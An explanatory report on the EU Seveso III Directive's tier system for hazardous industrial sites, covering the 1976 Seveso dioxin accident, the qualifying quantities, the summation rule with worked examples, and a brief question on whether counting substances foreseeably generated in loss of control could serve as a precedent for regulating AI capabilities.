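# Seveso III site tiers: qualifying quantities, the summation rule and substances generated in loss of control, and whether the last is a precedent for AI

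## The 1976 Seveso accident and how the directive sorts sites into tiers

The Seveso III Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is the European Union's law on preventing major accidents at industrial sites, such as refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots, that hold dangerous substances. Whether it applies to a site depends mainly on tonnage. A site that holds enough of the substances on the directive's list falls into a lower tier, and one that holds much more falls into an upper tier with heavier duties. The count includes substances stored on the site, as well as dangerous substances that are not there but could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control.

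The law takes its name from Seveso, a town north of Milan. In July 1976 a chemical reactor at a nearby factory overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a poison that nobody at the factory had intended to make.

### The accident at the ICMESA plant

The factory stood in Meda, next to Seveso. Its owner, ICMESA, was a subsidiary of the Swiss fragrance maker Givaudan, which the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche had bought in 1963. *Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016) reports that by 1969 the plant was producing 2,4,5-trichlorophenol (TCP), a chemical used to make the disinfectant in Roche's medicinal soaps.

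Workers made TCP in batches in a 10,000-litre reactor. They heated tetrachlorobenzene with caustic soda in a solvent, ethylene glycol, at about 150°C, and added xylene to carry off the water that formed. When no more water came off, they raised the temperature slowly to about 170°C to remove the xylene, drew off the glycol under vacuum, and flooded the batch with cold water to stop the reaction. They then added acid to turn the resulting salt into TCP. ICMESA had changed Givaudan's original recipe by using much stronger caustic soda (31.6% instead of 17.5%) and by distilling before adding the acid. Both changes kept the caustic soda and the glycol in contact for longer.

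If such a batch gets too hot, molecules of the trichlorophenol salt join in pairs to form 2,3,7,8-tetrachlorodibenzo-p-dioxin (TCDD), the most toxic of the dioxins. ICMESA knew about this side reaction and relied on careful temperature control to prevent it.

On Saturday 10 July 1976 the shift ended at 6 a.m. with a batch half done. The plant was not allowed to run over the weekend, according to a podcast from the trade magazine Chemical Processing, so the workers shut the reactor down and went home. They had removed only 15% of the solvent. The operating procedures permitted two ways of stopping: before removing any solvent, or after removing all of it and quenching the batch with water. Now the mixture stood there with no stirring and no active cooling, at 158°C. (Hailwood also gives 185°C as the last known temperature.)

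On either figure the batch should have been safe, because the main heat-releasing reaction begins only at about 220°C. Nobody could explain what had set it off until 1981, when the engineer T. G. Theofanous proposed a mechanism. The batch filled just over a third of the reactor, and superheated steam had heated the bare walls above the liquid to about 300°C. While the stirrer turned, mixing spread any extra heat through the liquid. Once it stopped, heat radiating from the walls could bring a thin layer at the surface to 220–230°C, enough to start the reaction there. *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a case study by the British safety regulator HSE, adds that later studies found weaker heat-releasing reactions that could also lead to a runaway, meaning a reaction that heats itself faster than it loses heat.

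At about 12:37 p.m. the pressure broke the reactor's bursting disc, a metal plate designed to give way before the vessel does. Maintenance staff heard a whistling sound and saw vapour pouring from a vent on the roof. The release lasted about twenty minutes. The company had chosen the disc's pressure setting to suit the compressed air it used to move materials into the reactor. HSE points out that a lower setting would have vented the batch earlier and at a less hazardous temperature. The disc's manufacturer had recommended a vessel to catch vented material, but the plant didn't have one.

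The cloud carried caustic soda, glycol, trichlorophenol salt and TCDD. *The Seveso accident* (Eskenazi, Warner and colleagues, 2018) puts the amount of TCDD at 15 to 30 kg, spread over 18 square kilometres. *Mortality and cancer incidence in a population exposed to TCDD* (Consonni, Rognoni and colleagues) puts it at more than 34 kg.

An inventory of the plant taken that morning would have listed the raw materials, the solvents and the TCP, but not that TCDD. Traces of TCDD do form in ordinary production, and *Embedding Chemistry and Pharmacy Into Sustainability* describes it as a known contaminant of Agent Orange, a defoliant derived from TCP that the US military used in the Vietnam War. But the kilograms that fell on Seveso formed because the batch overheated, as *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* also explains.

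Both the dioxin and the lapse of stopping the batch partway through were foreseeable, even though the physics that connected them was not. Five other firms, including BASF and Dow, had already had dioxin accidents. Italian prosecutors claimed, without dispute, that the reactor had never before been left in such a state, but Hailwood argues that anyone who had looked at how the staff worked would have seen that a stop partway through a batch was a realistic possibility. Nobody in 1976 understood the hot-wall mechanism that connected such a stop to the formation of dioxin.

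### What followed for people and land

The warnings came slowly. A foreman telephoned the deputy head of production at about 1 p.m., and the deputy head came to inspect the plant but noticed nothing unusual. At 7 p.m. the deputy head told the porter to contact the public health officer, who was away. Late on Sunday afternoon the company informed the mayors of Seveso and Meda and advised that people should not touch or eat local fruit and vegetables. The mayors designated a danger zone only on 15 July. The company did not disclose that the cloud contained TCDD until 23 July, thirteen days after the release, according to Consonni and colleagues. On the fiftieth anniversary, Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, spoke of very grave reticence and concealment, words quoted in the headline of il Giornale's *Disastro di Seveso, 50 anni fa la fuoriuscita di diossina* (2026).

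By then animals and plants were dying across the area, and children were developing chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease that dioxins cause. Doctors eventually counted nearly 200 cases. The authorities divided the land into three zones by the amount of TCDD in the soil. Starting on 26 July, they evacuated all 736 residents of zone A, which had more than 50 micrograms per square metre. The roughly 4,700 people in zone B (5 to 50 micrograms) stayed, though pregnant women and young children spent their days elsewhere. Another 31,800 lived in zone R, where the levels were lower. Crews demolished the houses in the worst part of zone A and dug away the top 50 cm of soil, and the Lombardy region later laid out a park there.

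HSE attributes no human deaths to TCDD. Consonni and colleagues followed 218,682 people who lived in and around the zones in 1976, up to the end of 2013, and found no rise in deaths from all causes or in total cancers over the whole period. However, in the first decade, men in zone A died of circulatory disease at twice the rate seen in the uncontaminated area, and some blood cancers were more common in the other zones. Many of these findings rest on few cases (four women with multiple myeloma, in one instance), so the size of each effect is uncertain, but the pattern agrees with other studies of TCDD.

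### From the first directive to the third

The European Community adopted its first directive on major industrial accidents in 1982. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) traces that directive to the disaster. The second, 96/82/EC or Seveso II, followed in 1996. The current one dates from July 2012, and member states had to bring it into national law by 1 June 2015.

Seveso II relied on an older EU system for classifying chemicals, which the EU had since replaced with a regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). CLP's rules also became definitive on 1 June 2015. The European Commission explained in its *Proposal for a Directive on control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (2010) that the main reason for a new directive was to align the list of substances in Annex I with CLP. Its review had otherwise found the existing provisions fit for purpose.

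The old system graded poisons as "toxic" or "very toxic". CLP sorts them into numbered categories of acute toxicity, with separate criteria for swallowing, skin absorption and inhalation. The old grades do not match the new categories, so legislators had to decide again which poisons the directive should cover and at what tonnage.

Because the directive relies on CLP classifications, sites can enter or leave the Seveso regime when a substance they hold is reclassified, even if nobody amends the directive. The Commission had wanted to correct unwanted results itself through delegated acts, which are secondary rules it adopts under powers granted by a directive. The final text sets out a slower procedure, in which the Commission assesses whether a substance could cause a major accident in practice and, if it could not, may propose that the Parliament and Council exclude it.

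### Sites, operators and tiers

The directive regulates establishments. An establishment is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including shared infrastructure, so the tonnages in separate units on one site count together. The operator is the person or company that runs the establishment, though national law may extend the term to whoever holds decisive economic or technical power over it. Each country appoints one or more public bodies, called the competent authority, to enforce the rules. The directive excludes military sites, pipelines between establishments, and offshore oil and gas, among other things.

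Annex I lists dangerous substances, some by name and some by CLP hazard category, and sets the tonnages, called qualifying quantities, that bring a site into each tier. A site that reaches the lower quantity but stays below the higher one is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the higher quantity is upper-tier. If no single substance reaches its qualifying quantity, the site can still fall into a tier under the summation rule, which adds up the amount of each substance present as a fraction of its qualifying quantity.

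By-products, residues and intermediates count as dangerous substances, just as raw materials and finished goods do. The "presence" of dangerous substances covers those on site, those the operator expects to have there, and those "which it is reasonable to foresee may be generated during loss of control" of a process or store. Seveso II already had a differently worded version of this last category. Whether ICMESA's reactor would qualify under it today depends on an estimate of how much TCDD the reactor could form.

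### What each tier must do

Every operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove to the competent authority at any time that it has done so. Its more specific duties depend on the site's tier.

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Notification to the competent authority | Yes | Yes |
| Written major-accident prevention policy | Yes | Yes |
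| Safety management system | Yes, or other appropriate means | Yes |
| Safety report | No | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
| Internal and external emergency plans | No | Yes, with a test at least every three years |
| Safety advice to people nearby, without their asking | No | Yes, at least every five years |
| Site inspection | Every three years | Every year |

In the notification, the operator tells the authority which substances are, or are likely to be, on site, in what quantity and physical form, what the site does with them, and what nearby could cause an accident or make one worse. For a new establishment, the operator must submit it a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. The operator must also report significant changes in advance, including any that would move the site from one tier to the other.

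The prevention policy is a shorter document on aims, responsibilities and management. In the safety report, which only upper-tier operators write, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified the possible accident scenarios, that it has taken the measures needed to prevent them, and that the design, operation and maintenance of the plant are safe enough. The authority examines the report and sends back its conclusions before a new site starts up. The authority must prohibit the use of any site, in either tier, where the preventive measures are seriously deficient.

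For an upper-tier site, the operator draws up the internal emergency plan and public authorities draw up the external one, which covers the area outside the site. An authority can waive the external plan if it gives reasons. It can also depart from the fixed inspection intervals if it plans its visits from a systematic appraisal of the hazards at each site. Neighbours must be sent safety advice without having to ask for it, a duty clearly connected to the events of July 1976, when people in Seveso went on eating food from their gardens for days after the accident.

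### The directive in numbers

The directive covered 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states in 2022, according to the European Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (September 2025). About 43% of them were upper tier. Germany had 34% of the total, followed by France with 11% and Italy with 9%. Many of the sites were not chemical factories. Sites that generate or distribute power were the largest group, at 15%, and another 11% stored fuel.

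Compliance looks good on paper but somewhat weaker in practice. About 96% of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan or permission to go without one, but in 2022 authorities had not tested 21% of the existing plans within the previous three years, which member states mostly attributed to the pandemic. Inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous reporting period, and the rest were on a schedule based on appraisal. The share of lower-tier sites visited at least every three years rose from 65% to 86%. Nine countries shut down a total of 67 sites for serious deficiencies.

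The Commission also counts 22 major accidents a year for 2019 to 2022 and treats the low number as evidence that the directive works. That figure appears to come from dividing all 87 events in the EU's accident database by four, but 24 of those events were near misses. The 62 that met the criteria for a major accident average 15.5 a year. Reports can take up to two years to appear, however, so the total for 2022 (six major accidents, against 24 the year before) will probably grow. A low count alone also cannot show how many accidents there would have been without the directive.

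### The question for AI

AI developers also face hazards that do not exist when their work begins. They produce a model, the program at the core of an AI system, by training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers over a vast number of examples until it performs well. A capability is something the model can do, such as writing software or finding security flaws in it. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a law or a company's own framework requires more safeguards. Some capabilities have appeared abruptly, without developers planning for them. Could a law require developers to count, before training starts, the capabilities training might foreseeably generate, as Seveso III requires operators to count the substances a runaway reaction might generate?

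## Listing what is on site and finding each qualifying quantity

To determine a site's tier, the operator first lists the dangerous substances there and how much of each is present. Each amount is then compared with the qualifying quantity for that substance. To find the qualifying quantity, the operator classifies the substance under CLP and looks for it by name in Part 2 of Annex I to *Directive 2012/18/EU*. If it is not named there, the quantities for its hazard category in Part 1 apply.

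### How much is on site

The relevant quantity is the largest amount present, or likely to be present, at any one time across the whole establishment. Practice differs on how to determine it. According to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), an operator may have to use the amounts it anticipates, the capacity of its tanks or the amount its permit allows. The answers come from discussions between the Commission and its expert group on the directive. They show how regulators read the directive but are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

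The directive has no exemption for a site that exceeds a threshold for only a few months, so the directive's duties can apply during that time. An operator whose stock temporarily falls below the threshold may prefer to keep complying, because otherwise it would have to submit its notification and safety report again when the stock recovers.

In one of the group's examples, a warehouse operator holds 20 tonnes of substances in the most toxic category and argues that 16 of them are only in transit. The directive exempts intermediate storage during transport, but only outside establishments. The group rejected the argument because the purpose of a warehouse is storage and 20 tonnes are there continuously. Twenty tonnes is the upper-tier quantity for that category, and if the 16 tonnes had been excluded, the remaining 4 would have been too little even for the lower tier.

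Solvents also count, although one company claimed that the directive's wording excluded them. Fuel in an airport's own storage tanks and pipes counts, but fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft does not.

### From classification to tonnage

CLP classifies poisons that people might swallow by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. A substance is in acute toxicity category 1 if that dose is below 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and in category 2 if it is from 5 to 50 mg (Trainor, Bosworth and colleagues, 2008, *Adapting the EU Seveso II Directive for the Globally Harmonised System*). Part 1 of Annex I groups the CLP classes into health hazards (H), physical hazards such as fire and explosion (P), hazards to the aquatic environment (E), and dangerous reactions with water (O).

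Some substances have a classification that is binding throughout the EU. For the rest, the operator relies on the classification chosen by the manufacturer or importer. White phosphorus, for instance, has a binding classification under three headings: it catches fire in air (P7), it is acutely toxic (H2), and it poisons aquatic life (E1). When a substance falls under several headings, the lowest qualifying quantity applies, so the lower-tier threshold for white phosphorus is 50 tonnes rather than the 100 tonnes set for the environmental category.

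These are some of the quantities in Annex I, in tonnes:

| Entry | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| H1: acute toxic, category 1 | 5 | 20 |
| H2: acute toxic, category 2, or category 3 if inhaled | 50 | 200 |
| P2: flammable gases | 10 | 50 |
| P5a: the most flammable liquids, and others kept above their boiling point | 10 | 50 |
| P5b: flammable liquids under hazardous heat or pressure | 50 | 200 |
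| P5c: other flammable liquids | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |
| Dioxins and furans, as TCDD equivalent | none | 0.001 |

The smallest quantity is one kilogram and the largest is 50 million times as much.

The last five rows are named substances. Part 2 has 48 such entries, and the quantities listed there normally replace those of the substance's hazard category. Without their own entries, chlorine and methanol would both fall under H2, at 50 and 200 tonnes. Methanol's entry favours the operator because its quantities are higher than those for H2. A named substance keeps its listed quantities whatever its physical state, so they still apply to a gas stored as a pressurised liquid.

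Note 21 to the annex makes an exception for the last seven names on the list. Propylamine, one of the seven, has qualifying quantities of 500 and 2,000 tonnes. But if an operator keeps it above its boiling point, it also belongs to category P5a, and the lower quantities of 10 and 50 tonnes apply.

Ammonium nitrate, which is used in both fertiliser and explosives, is also easy to misclassify because it has four entries in Part 2. Fertiliser that can keep decomposing once it has started reaches the lower tier at 5,000 tonnes. Material that fails its specification, or that a customer returns for reworking, reaches it at 10 tonnes. A farm supplier could therefore change tier by taking back a relatively small amount of spoiled stock.

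Some entries cover a group of substances, and the operator adds up the quantities of all those on site. Entry 33 lists carcinogens, with a lower-tier quantity of 0.5 tonnes. In an example from HSE's *FAQs by Regulation*, a site is lower tier because it has 0.3 tonnes of 2-naphthylamine and 0.2 tonnes of dimethyl sulphate, which together reach that quantity, although the two have different hazard classifications.

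For dioxins and the related furans the operator first multiplies the mass of each compound by a factor for its toxicity relative to TCDD:

TCDD equivalent = m₁ × f₁ + m₂ × f₂ + …

TCDD has a factor of 1. The dioxin with eight chlorine atoms has a factor of 0.0003, so it would take more than three tonnes of it to match one kilogram of TCDD.

Six of the named entries, including dioxins and methyl isocyanate, have an upper-tier quantity but no lower-tier one. The expert group confirmed that holding less than the upper-tier quantity does not by itself bring in the lower-tier duties. A site with only one of these substances therefore has no duties under the directive until it reaches the upper-tier quantity, when all of them apply.

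### Hot liquids and small amounts

For flammable liquids, the category depends on how the operator stores and uses them. The expert group considered a site with 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a solvent, at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes in use above the boiling point. It concluded that the operator should treat the three amounts as if they were different substances, in categories P5c, P5b and P5a respectively, rather than apply the threshold for the most dangerous condition to the whole stock.

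On that reading, the 5,000 tonnes reach the lower-tier threshold, and neither of the smaller amounts reaches any threshold alone. If all 5,015 tonnes had counted as P5a, the total would have been about 100 times the upper-tier threshold. Where conditions fluctuate, the group advises operators to assume the worst ones.

Operators can ignore a substance under Note 3, the 2% rule, if the amount on site is no more than 2% of the relevant qualifying quantity and is kept where it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For an unnamed flammable gas, 2% of the lower-tier quantity is 200 kg. Cylinders in a shed by the perimeter fence might meet the location condition, but the same cylinders beside a large solvent tank would not, because a fire there could spread to the tank. HSE gives no fixed safe distance and expects a risk assessment that covers the properties of the substances, the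 possible accidents and any protective measures.

The official answers are not fully consistent on how to treat a stock divided across a site. The expert group allows an operator to apply the 2% rule to a substance in one location even when the site holds more than 2% elsewhere. HSE tells operators to add up the contents of many small vessels, even if each is below 2%, because the size of the containers is irrelevant. These answers can both be right if the vessels in HSE's case stand together, but neither defines how far apart two stores must be to count as separate locations.

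If a substance has two hazards, the 2% test applies to each separately. For example, 1.5 tonnes of a chemical that is not listed by name and is both acutely toxic (H2) and harmful to aquatic life (E1) is 3% of the lower-tier quantity for H2 but only 1.5% of that for E1. If the chemical is suitably isolated, it counts towards the health-hazard total but is left out of the environmental one. The rule affects only whether the site is covered. At an upper-tier site, the operator must still mention the isolated stock in the safety report and explain why it poses no major-accident hazard.

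### Waste and other materials without a classification

CLP does not cover some dangerous materials, mainly waste. Under Note 5, if such a material has, or is likely to have, equivalent potential to cause a major accident under the conditions on the site, the operator provisionally assigns it to the most similar category or named substance.

The operator first tries to classify waste as a mixture under CLP procedures. If that fails, the expert group suggests using the waste's origin, practical experience, tests, or its classification under transport or waste law. The group treats contaminated soil the same way when a site stores or processes it, but not while it is still in the ground. Wood (2009) notes in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria* that the composition of hazardous waste often changes too frequently for a stable classification, so the solution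 "must often be pragmatic". Two competent operators could therefore reasonably put the same drum of waste in different categories.

### When the classification changes

Suppose a site holds 30 tonnes of a category 2 poison and nothing else. That is below the 50-tonne lower-tier threshold for H2, so the directive doesn't apply. If new toxicity data move the poison to category 1, the thresholds become 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 for the upper, and the site becomes upper-tier.

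Under HSE's guidance, operators who change tier because of a reclassification get longer to produce a safety report and emergency plans than those who change tier through their own decisions. Trainor and colleagues cite an estimate that the analysis and report writing for these duties cost British operators from about £35,000 for a storage site to £220,000 for a refinery, at prices from the early 2000s.

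In 2004, the EU moved chromium trioxide, which electroplaters use, from "toxic" to "very toxic" under the old classification system, which cut its thresholds by a factor of ten. Some in the industry objected that the change could bring many workshops that were not major hazards under the directive. Wood comments that it made no difference whether they were right, because nobody had the power to exempt a substance without new legislation.

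Reclassifying a substance as less hazardous usually matters less than reclassifying it as more hazardous, which can push a site's total over the threshold. Many British sites qualify through a combination of substances, as Trainor and colleagues point out, so a milder classification for one of them often leaves the tier unchanged.

The switch to CLP could have taken some large hazards out of scope. The old system ranked gases by the mass a person inhales, whereas the new one ranks them by the number of molecules. This makes light gases rank as less hazardous than before, and ammonia would have moved to a less severe class. The European Commission therefore proposed to list ammonia, boron trifluoride and hydrogen sulphide by name to keep their thresholds unchanged. All three are now in Part 2.

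Article 4 sets out a procedure for excluding a substance that the list covers without good reason. An industry association usually starts it by persuading a member state to notify the Commission. The standard is that the substance should be unable, in practice, to cause a major accident. Governments vote on an exclusion by qualified majority, and no country can exclude a substance on its own.

Under Seveso II, an authority could let an individual upper-tier site write a shorter safety report if a substance there could not create a major hazard. Wood counted only 12 approvals in the whole EU by 2009, and some countries thought the saving was too small to justify the work of proving that a site qualified.

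### Where the tonnages came from

Listing substances with threshold tonnages predates the Seveso accident. In 1972 the British government gave local planners a list of substances and quantities that might make a site a major hazard, and admitted that compiling it had required "some arbitrary assumption". The chemical safety specialist V. C. Marshall recounts this in *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards* (1982). After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974, a committee of experts produced a second list, which lowered the chlorine threshold from 25 tonnes to 10.

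The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979) describes its tonnages as estimates of the minimum quantity that could cause a major accident. The Commission also kept the scope narrow so that notifications would not overwhelm the authorities, and it set the limits for carcinogens by analogy with those for the most toxic substances.

Around 1980 D. C. Wilson of Britain's Harwell Laboratory described a way to estimate such a minimum in *Flixborough Versus Seveso*. The difficulty was comparing a toxic gas with a fire or an explosion, so Wilson asked how much of each substance would endanger one square kilometre. For a toxic gas, the area ended where the concentration fell to twice the limit for brief exposure at work. For a persistent poison like TCDD, the area had to be uninhabitable for a year.

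The quantity for chlorine came to 10 tonnes, assuming a puncture in the tank above the liquid level. If the whole tank broke apart, 2 tonnes would do as much harm. Wilson then calculated quantities for other volatile liquids by scaling from chlorine. The quantity needed for a cloud of a given size is roughly proportional to L/p, where L is the concentration people can tolerate in an emergency and p is the vapour pressure, a measure of how readily the liquid evaporates. For flammable gases, past accidents suggested that a cloud of ordinary hydrocarbons needs about 5 tonnes of vapour to explode in the open.

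Most of Wilson's results were close to the British thresholds then in draft, though some differed by a factor of up to five. Wilson acknowledged that one square kilometre was an arbitrary choice. A larger area would have raised the figures for toxic gases.

Some of these early quantities match those in force now. Britain's 1982 list, *Schedule 1 List of Hazardous Substances*, sets chlorine at 10 tonnes, sulphur trioxide at 15 and ethylene oxide at 5, which are also the directive's lower-tier quantities today. Others have changed considerably, such as phosgene's, which was 2 tonnes and is now 0.3.

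The first Seveso directive relied mainly on a list of about 180 named substances. Seveso II replaced most of them with hazard categories and kept a short list of names for substances that needed different thresholds. Wood explains several of these exceptions. Chlorine and methyl isocyanate are listed because of their accident history, methyl isocyanate after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India. Methanol has a higher threshold for "pragmatic reasons", and ethylene oxide has its own for "political reasons". Liquefied petroleum gas got thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes instead of 10 and 50 because the lower figures would have brought in too many sites. Petrol has a high threshold partly to exclude filling stations.

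Later accidents led to further changes. After the ammonium nitrate explosion at Toulouse in 2001, the EU increased the number of entries for the substance from two to four.

### Do the tonnages measure risk?

Marshall had criticised how the draft of the first directive treated highly toxic substances. A tonne of chlorine is in theory enough to kill 3.5 million people, but in the gas attack at Ypres in 1915 each tonne killed about 30, even though conditions strongly favoured the attackers. A poison has to spread to reach its victims. A gas stored under pressure spreads by itself when released, while a solid mostly stays where it is.

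Yet the draft set the qualifying quantity at 100 to 500 kg for arsenic oxides, which are solids, and at 50 tonnes for chlorine. In 1976 an accident at Manfredonia in southern Italy had released about 10 tonnes of arsenic oxides and killed nobody. The quantity for mustard gas was one kilogram, which implied that it was 50,000 times as dangerous as chlorine, although chlorine had been far more lethal in the First World War. Marshall thought the figures for chlorine, ammonia and other common toxic gases made rough sense.

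Marshall wanted to replace the long list of poisons with a general test. Any pressurised system that could release 100 million lethal doses would need special controls, with a stricter limit for dioxin because it persists in soil. The count of doses would have included substances that form only under fault conditions, as dioxin did at Seveso.

The legislators did not adopt this test. Mustard gas no longer has its own entry, but the thresholds for arsenic trioxide and dioxin are still 100 kg and 1 kg. When the Commission drafted the dioxin figure, estimates of the Seveso release ranged from 0.25 kg to about 3 kg. Later estimates are at least five times higher, but the threshold has not changed.

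Marshall reviewed the annexes for the Commission in 1985, and Wood, writing from the Commission's own research centre, traces most of the thresholds for flammable and explosive categories to that review. She found no clear explanation for the thresholds for toxic categories. Her best guess is that experts chose cautious minimum quantities for a number of important poisons, perhaps considering past accidents or the size of the smallest containers. She calls the thresholds for categories "highly imperfect proxies for hazard potential".

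A small difference in boiling point could greatly change the qualifying quantity for pentane, a common industrial liquid. Under the old classification, a liquid with a low enough flash point was "extremely flammable" if it boiled at 35°C or below. Some tests put pentane's boiling point at 35°C and others at 36°C. A site became upper tier with 50 tonnes of pentane if the first figure was used, but with 50,000 tonnes if the second was. Categories P5a and P5c have the same two upper-tier thresholds today.

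A tonnage also leaves out much of what determines the danger to neighbours. Trainor and colleagues, who worked for HSE and its laboratory, call the test an "approximate screen" that misses packaging, vapour pressure, process conditions and the geography of the area. The European aerosol industry overstates its case when it complains, in FEA's *Seveso III Directive*, that the rules treat liquefied gas in small cans as if it were in bulk tanks. Aerosols containing flammable gas have a lower-tier quantity of 150 tonnes, compared with 50 for the gas in bulk.

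Defenders of the system concede most of this, but reply that a test of scope has to be simple. Marshall's own account of how to calculate the risk from a chlorine tank shows why. The calculation needs the size and speed of the release, the wind's speed and direction and the stability of the air, each with its probability, and then the number of people nearby and how many would get indoors. The result is no more accurate than the least accurate of these figures. An operator would have to do much of the work of a safety report to find out whether it had to write one. Tonnages can be checked against delivery notes and tank sizes, and the same figures apply to every industry and country, which makes them harder to adjust in favour of one.

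Wood adds that the category thresholds had gone almost unchallenged, and that the EU had treated particular substances that caused trouble as exceptions. The reply is a convincing defence of using tonnages, but it does less to justify any particular number. Even a simple threshold can have a published derivation. The Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act* describes separate methods for toxic, flammable and explosive substances, their limitations, and the options that officials considered and rejected.

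## Adding up quantities below the thresholds

If only single substances counted, an operator could keep 9 tonnes of chlorine beside 49 tonnes of another toxic gas and have no duties under the directive. The summation rule, in Note 4 to Annex I of *Directive 2012/18/EU*, closes this gap. The operator divides each quantity by its qualifying quantity and adds up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

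Here q is the tonnage of a substance or hazard category on the site, and Q is its qualifying quantity for a given tier. A total of 1 or more puts the site in that tier. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH), which apply most of Seveso III in Great Britain, repeat the rule almost word for word.

The operator first calculates the sum with the upper-tier quantities and, if the total is below 1, repeats it with the lower-tier quantities. The rule applies when no single substance reaches the quantity for the tier being tested, so a site that is already lower tier because of one substance still needs the upper-tier sum.

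HSE gives the example of a site with 10 tonnes of acetylene and 20 tonnes of other flammable gases that Annex I does not name. The lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds are 5 and 50 tonnes for acetylene, and 10 and 50 tonnes for the unnamed gases. Either stock alone is enough to make the site lower tier. The upper-tier sum is 10/50 + 20/50 = 0.6, which is below 1, so the site remains lower tier.

### Three separate sums

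The operator does the calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. The site falls into the tier if any of the three totals reaches 1.

| Sum | Hazard categories | Named substances that also go in |
|---|---|---|
| Health | H1 to H3 | Those that are acutely toxic (category 1 or 2, or category 3 if inhaled) or that seriously damage organs after one exposure |
| Physical | P1 to P8 | Explosives, organic peroxides, and flammable, oxidising, self-reactive or pyrophoric substances |
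| Environmental | E1 and E2 | Those in the more severe classes of hazard to aquatic life |

Note 4 gives no reason for the separation. An obvious one is that a toxic cloud, an explosion and a spill into a river do different kinds of harm, so it is hard to say what a total across all three would measure.

Many substances belong in more than one sum, and white phosphorus belongs in all three. Its lowest qualifying quantity under any heading decides whether it brings a site into a tier by itself. For the sums, however, the operator uses the lowest quantity within each group under Note 6, which is 50 tonnes for health hazards, 50 for physical hazards and 100 for environmental hazards. A stock of 20 tonnes therefore adds 0.4 to the health sum, 0.4 to the physical sum and 0.2 to the environmental sum.

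Under the same note, the operator uses the lower threshold when a substance has two hazards in one group. *COMAH 2015* (Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday, 2015), a paper from HSE's laboratory, gives the example of a liquid that is both flammable (P5c, 5,000 tonnes) and self-reactive (P6b, 50 tonnes). The operator divides the quantity held by 50 tonnes.

Operators leave some substances out of the sums. Note 4 does not include section O, which covers dangerous reactions with water. A site could hold 90 tonnes of a substance that reacts violently with water and 90 tonnes of another that gives off flammable gas when wet, each with a lower-tier quantity of 100 tonnes, and the two would not be added together. HSE also tells operators to leave out any named substance that has none of the hazard classes in Part 1. Such a substance counts only towards its own threshold. Isolated stocks that qualify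 under the 2% rule are also left out.

Six named entries, including dioxins, have no lower-tier quantity, so the lower-tier formula has nothing to divide them by, and Note 4 gives no instruction for this case. They count normally in the upper-tier sum. The Seveso Expert Group says that each dioxin's classification decides which sums it enters, and that many probably belong under health or environment. If TCDD goes into the health sum, half a kilogram of it adds 0.5, and 100 tonnes of H2 poisons would add another 0.5 (100/200), making the site upper tier.

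### Combining named and unnamed substances

Regulators asked the expert group how to combine x tonnes of chlorine (lower-tier quantity 10 tonnes) with y tonnes of unnamed H2 poisons (50 tonnes). One option was to pool the tonnages and divide by the category's quantity, (x + y)/50. The group chose the other:

x/10 + y/50

The operator divides the amount of each substance by that substance's own qualifying quantity, then adds the fractions. With 8 tonnes of each, this gives 0.96, whereas pooling the tonnages would incorrectly give 0.32.

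The rule also applies to two named substances. In another of the group's examples, a company holds 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide, below the lower-tier quantity of 5 tonnes for each. The sum is 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6, so the site is lower tier.

The operator must add the carcinogens in entry 33 together for the entry itself and also include each one in the sums that match its own classification. For example, HSE puts 2-naphthylamine in the environmental sum and dimethyl sulphate in the health sum.

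The site that keeps o-xylene under three different conditions also needs an upper-tier sum, which is 5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.25. The 15 hot tonnes contribute more to that total than the other 5,000 tonnes do, but the site stays in the lower tier because the total is below 1.

### A site just outside the lower tier

Suppose a site has 8 tonnes of chlorine, 8 tonnes of unnamed H2 poisons, 500 tonnes of P5c flammable liquids and 15 tonnes of substances in category E1, which are very toxic to aquatic life. None of the unnamed substances has a second hazard. No stock reaches its lower-tier quantity, so the operator calculates the sums.

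| Sum | Lower-tier calculation | Lower-tier total | Upper-tier total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8/10 + 8/50 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Physical | 8/10 + 500/5,000 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Environmental | 8/10 + 15/100 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

All three lower-tier totals are below 1, so the directive does not apply. But just 400 kg more chlorine, or 2 tonnes more H2 poisons, would bring the health total to exactly 1, which is enough for the directive to apply.

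The result depends on chlorine belonging in all three sums. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gave chlorine's binding classification in its *Opinion on the application for approval of the active substance* (2016): an oxidising gas, toxic if inhaled (category 3), and very toxic to aquatic life. The Italian authority that evaluated chlorine proposed moving it to category 2 for inhalation, and a supplier's entry in ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria* already lists it in that category. The difference does not matter here because both categories fall under H2 for inhalation, and chlorine has its own qualifying quantities in any case.

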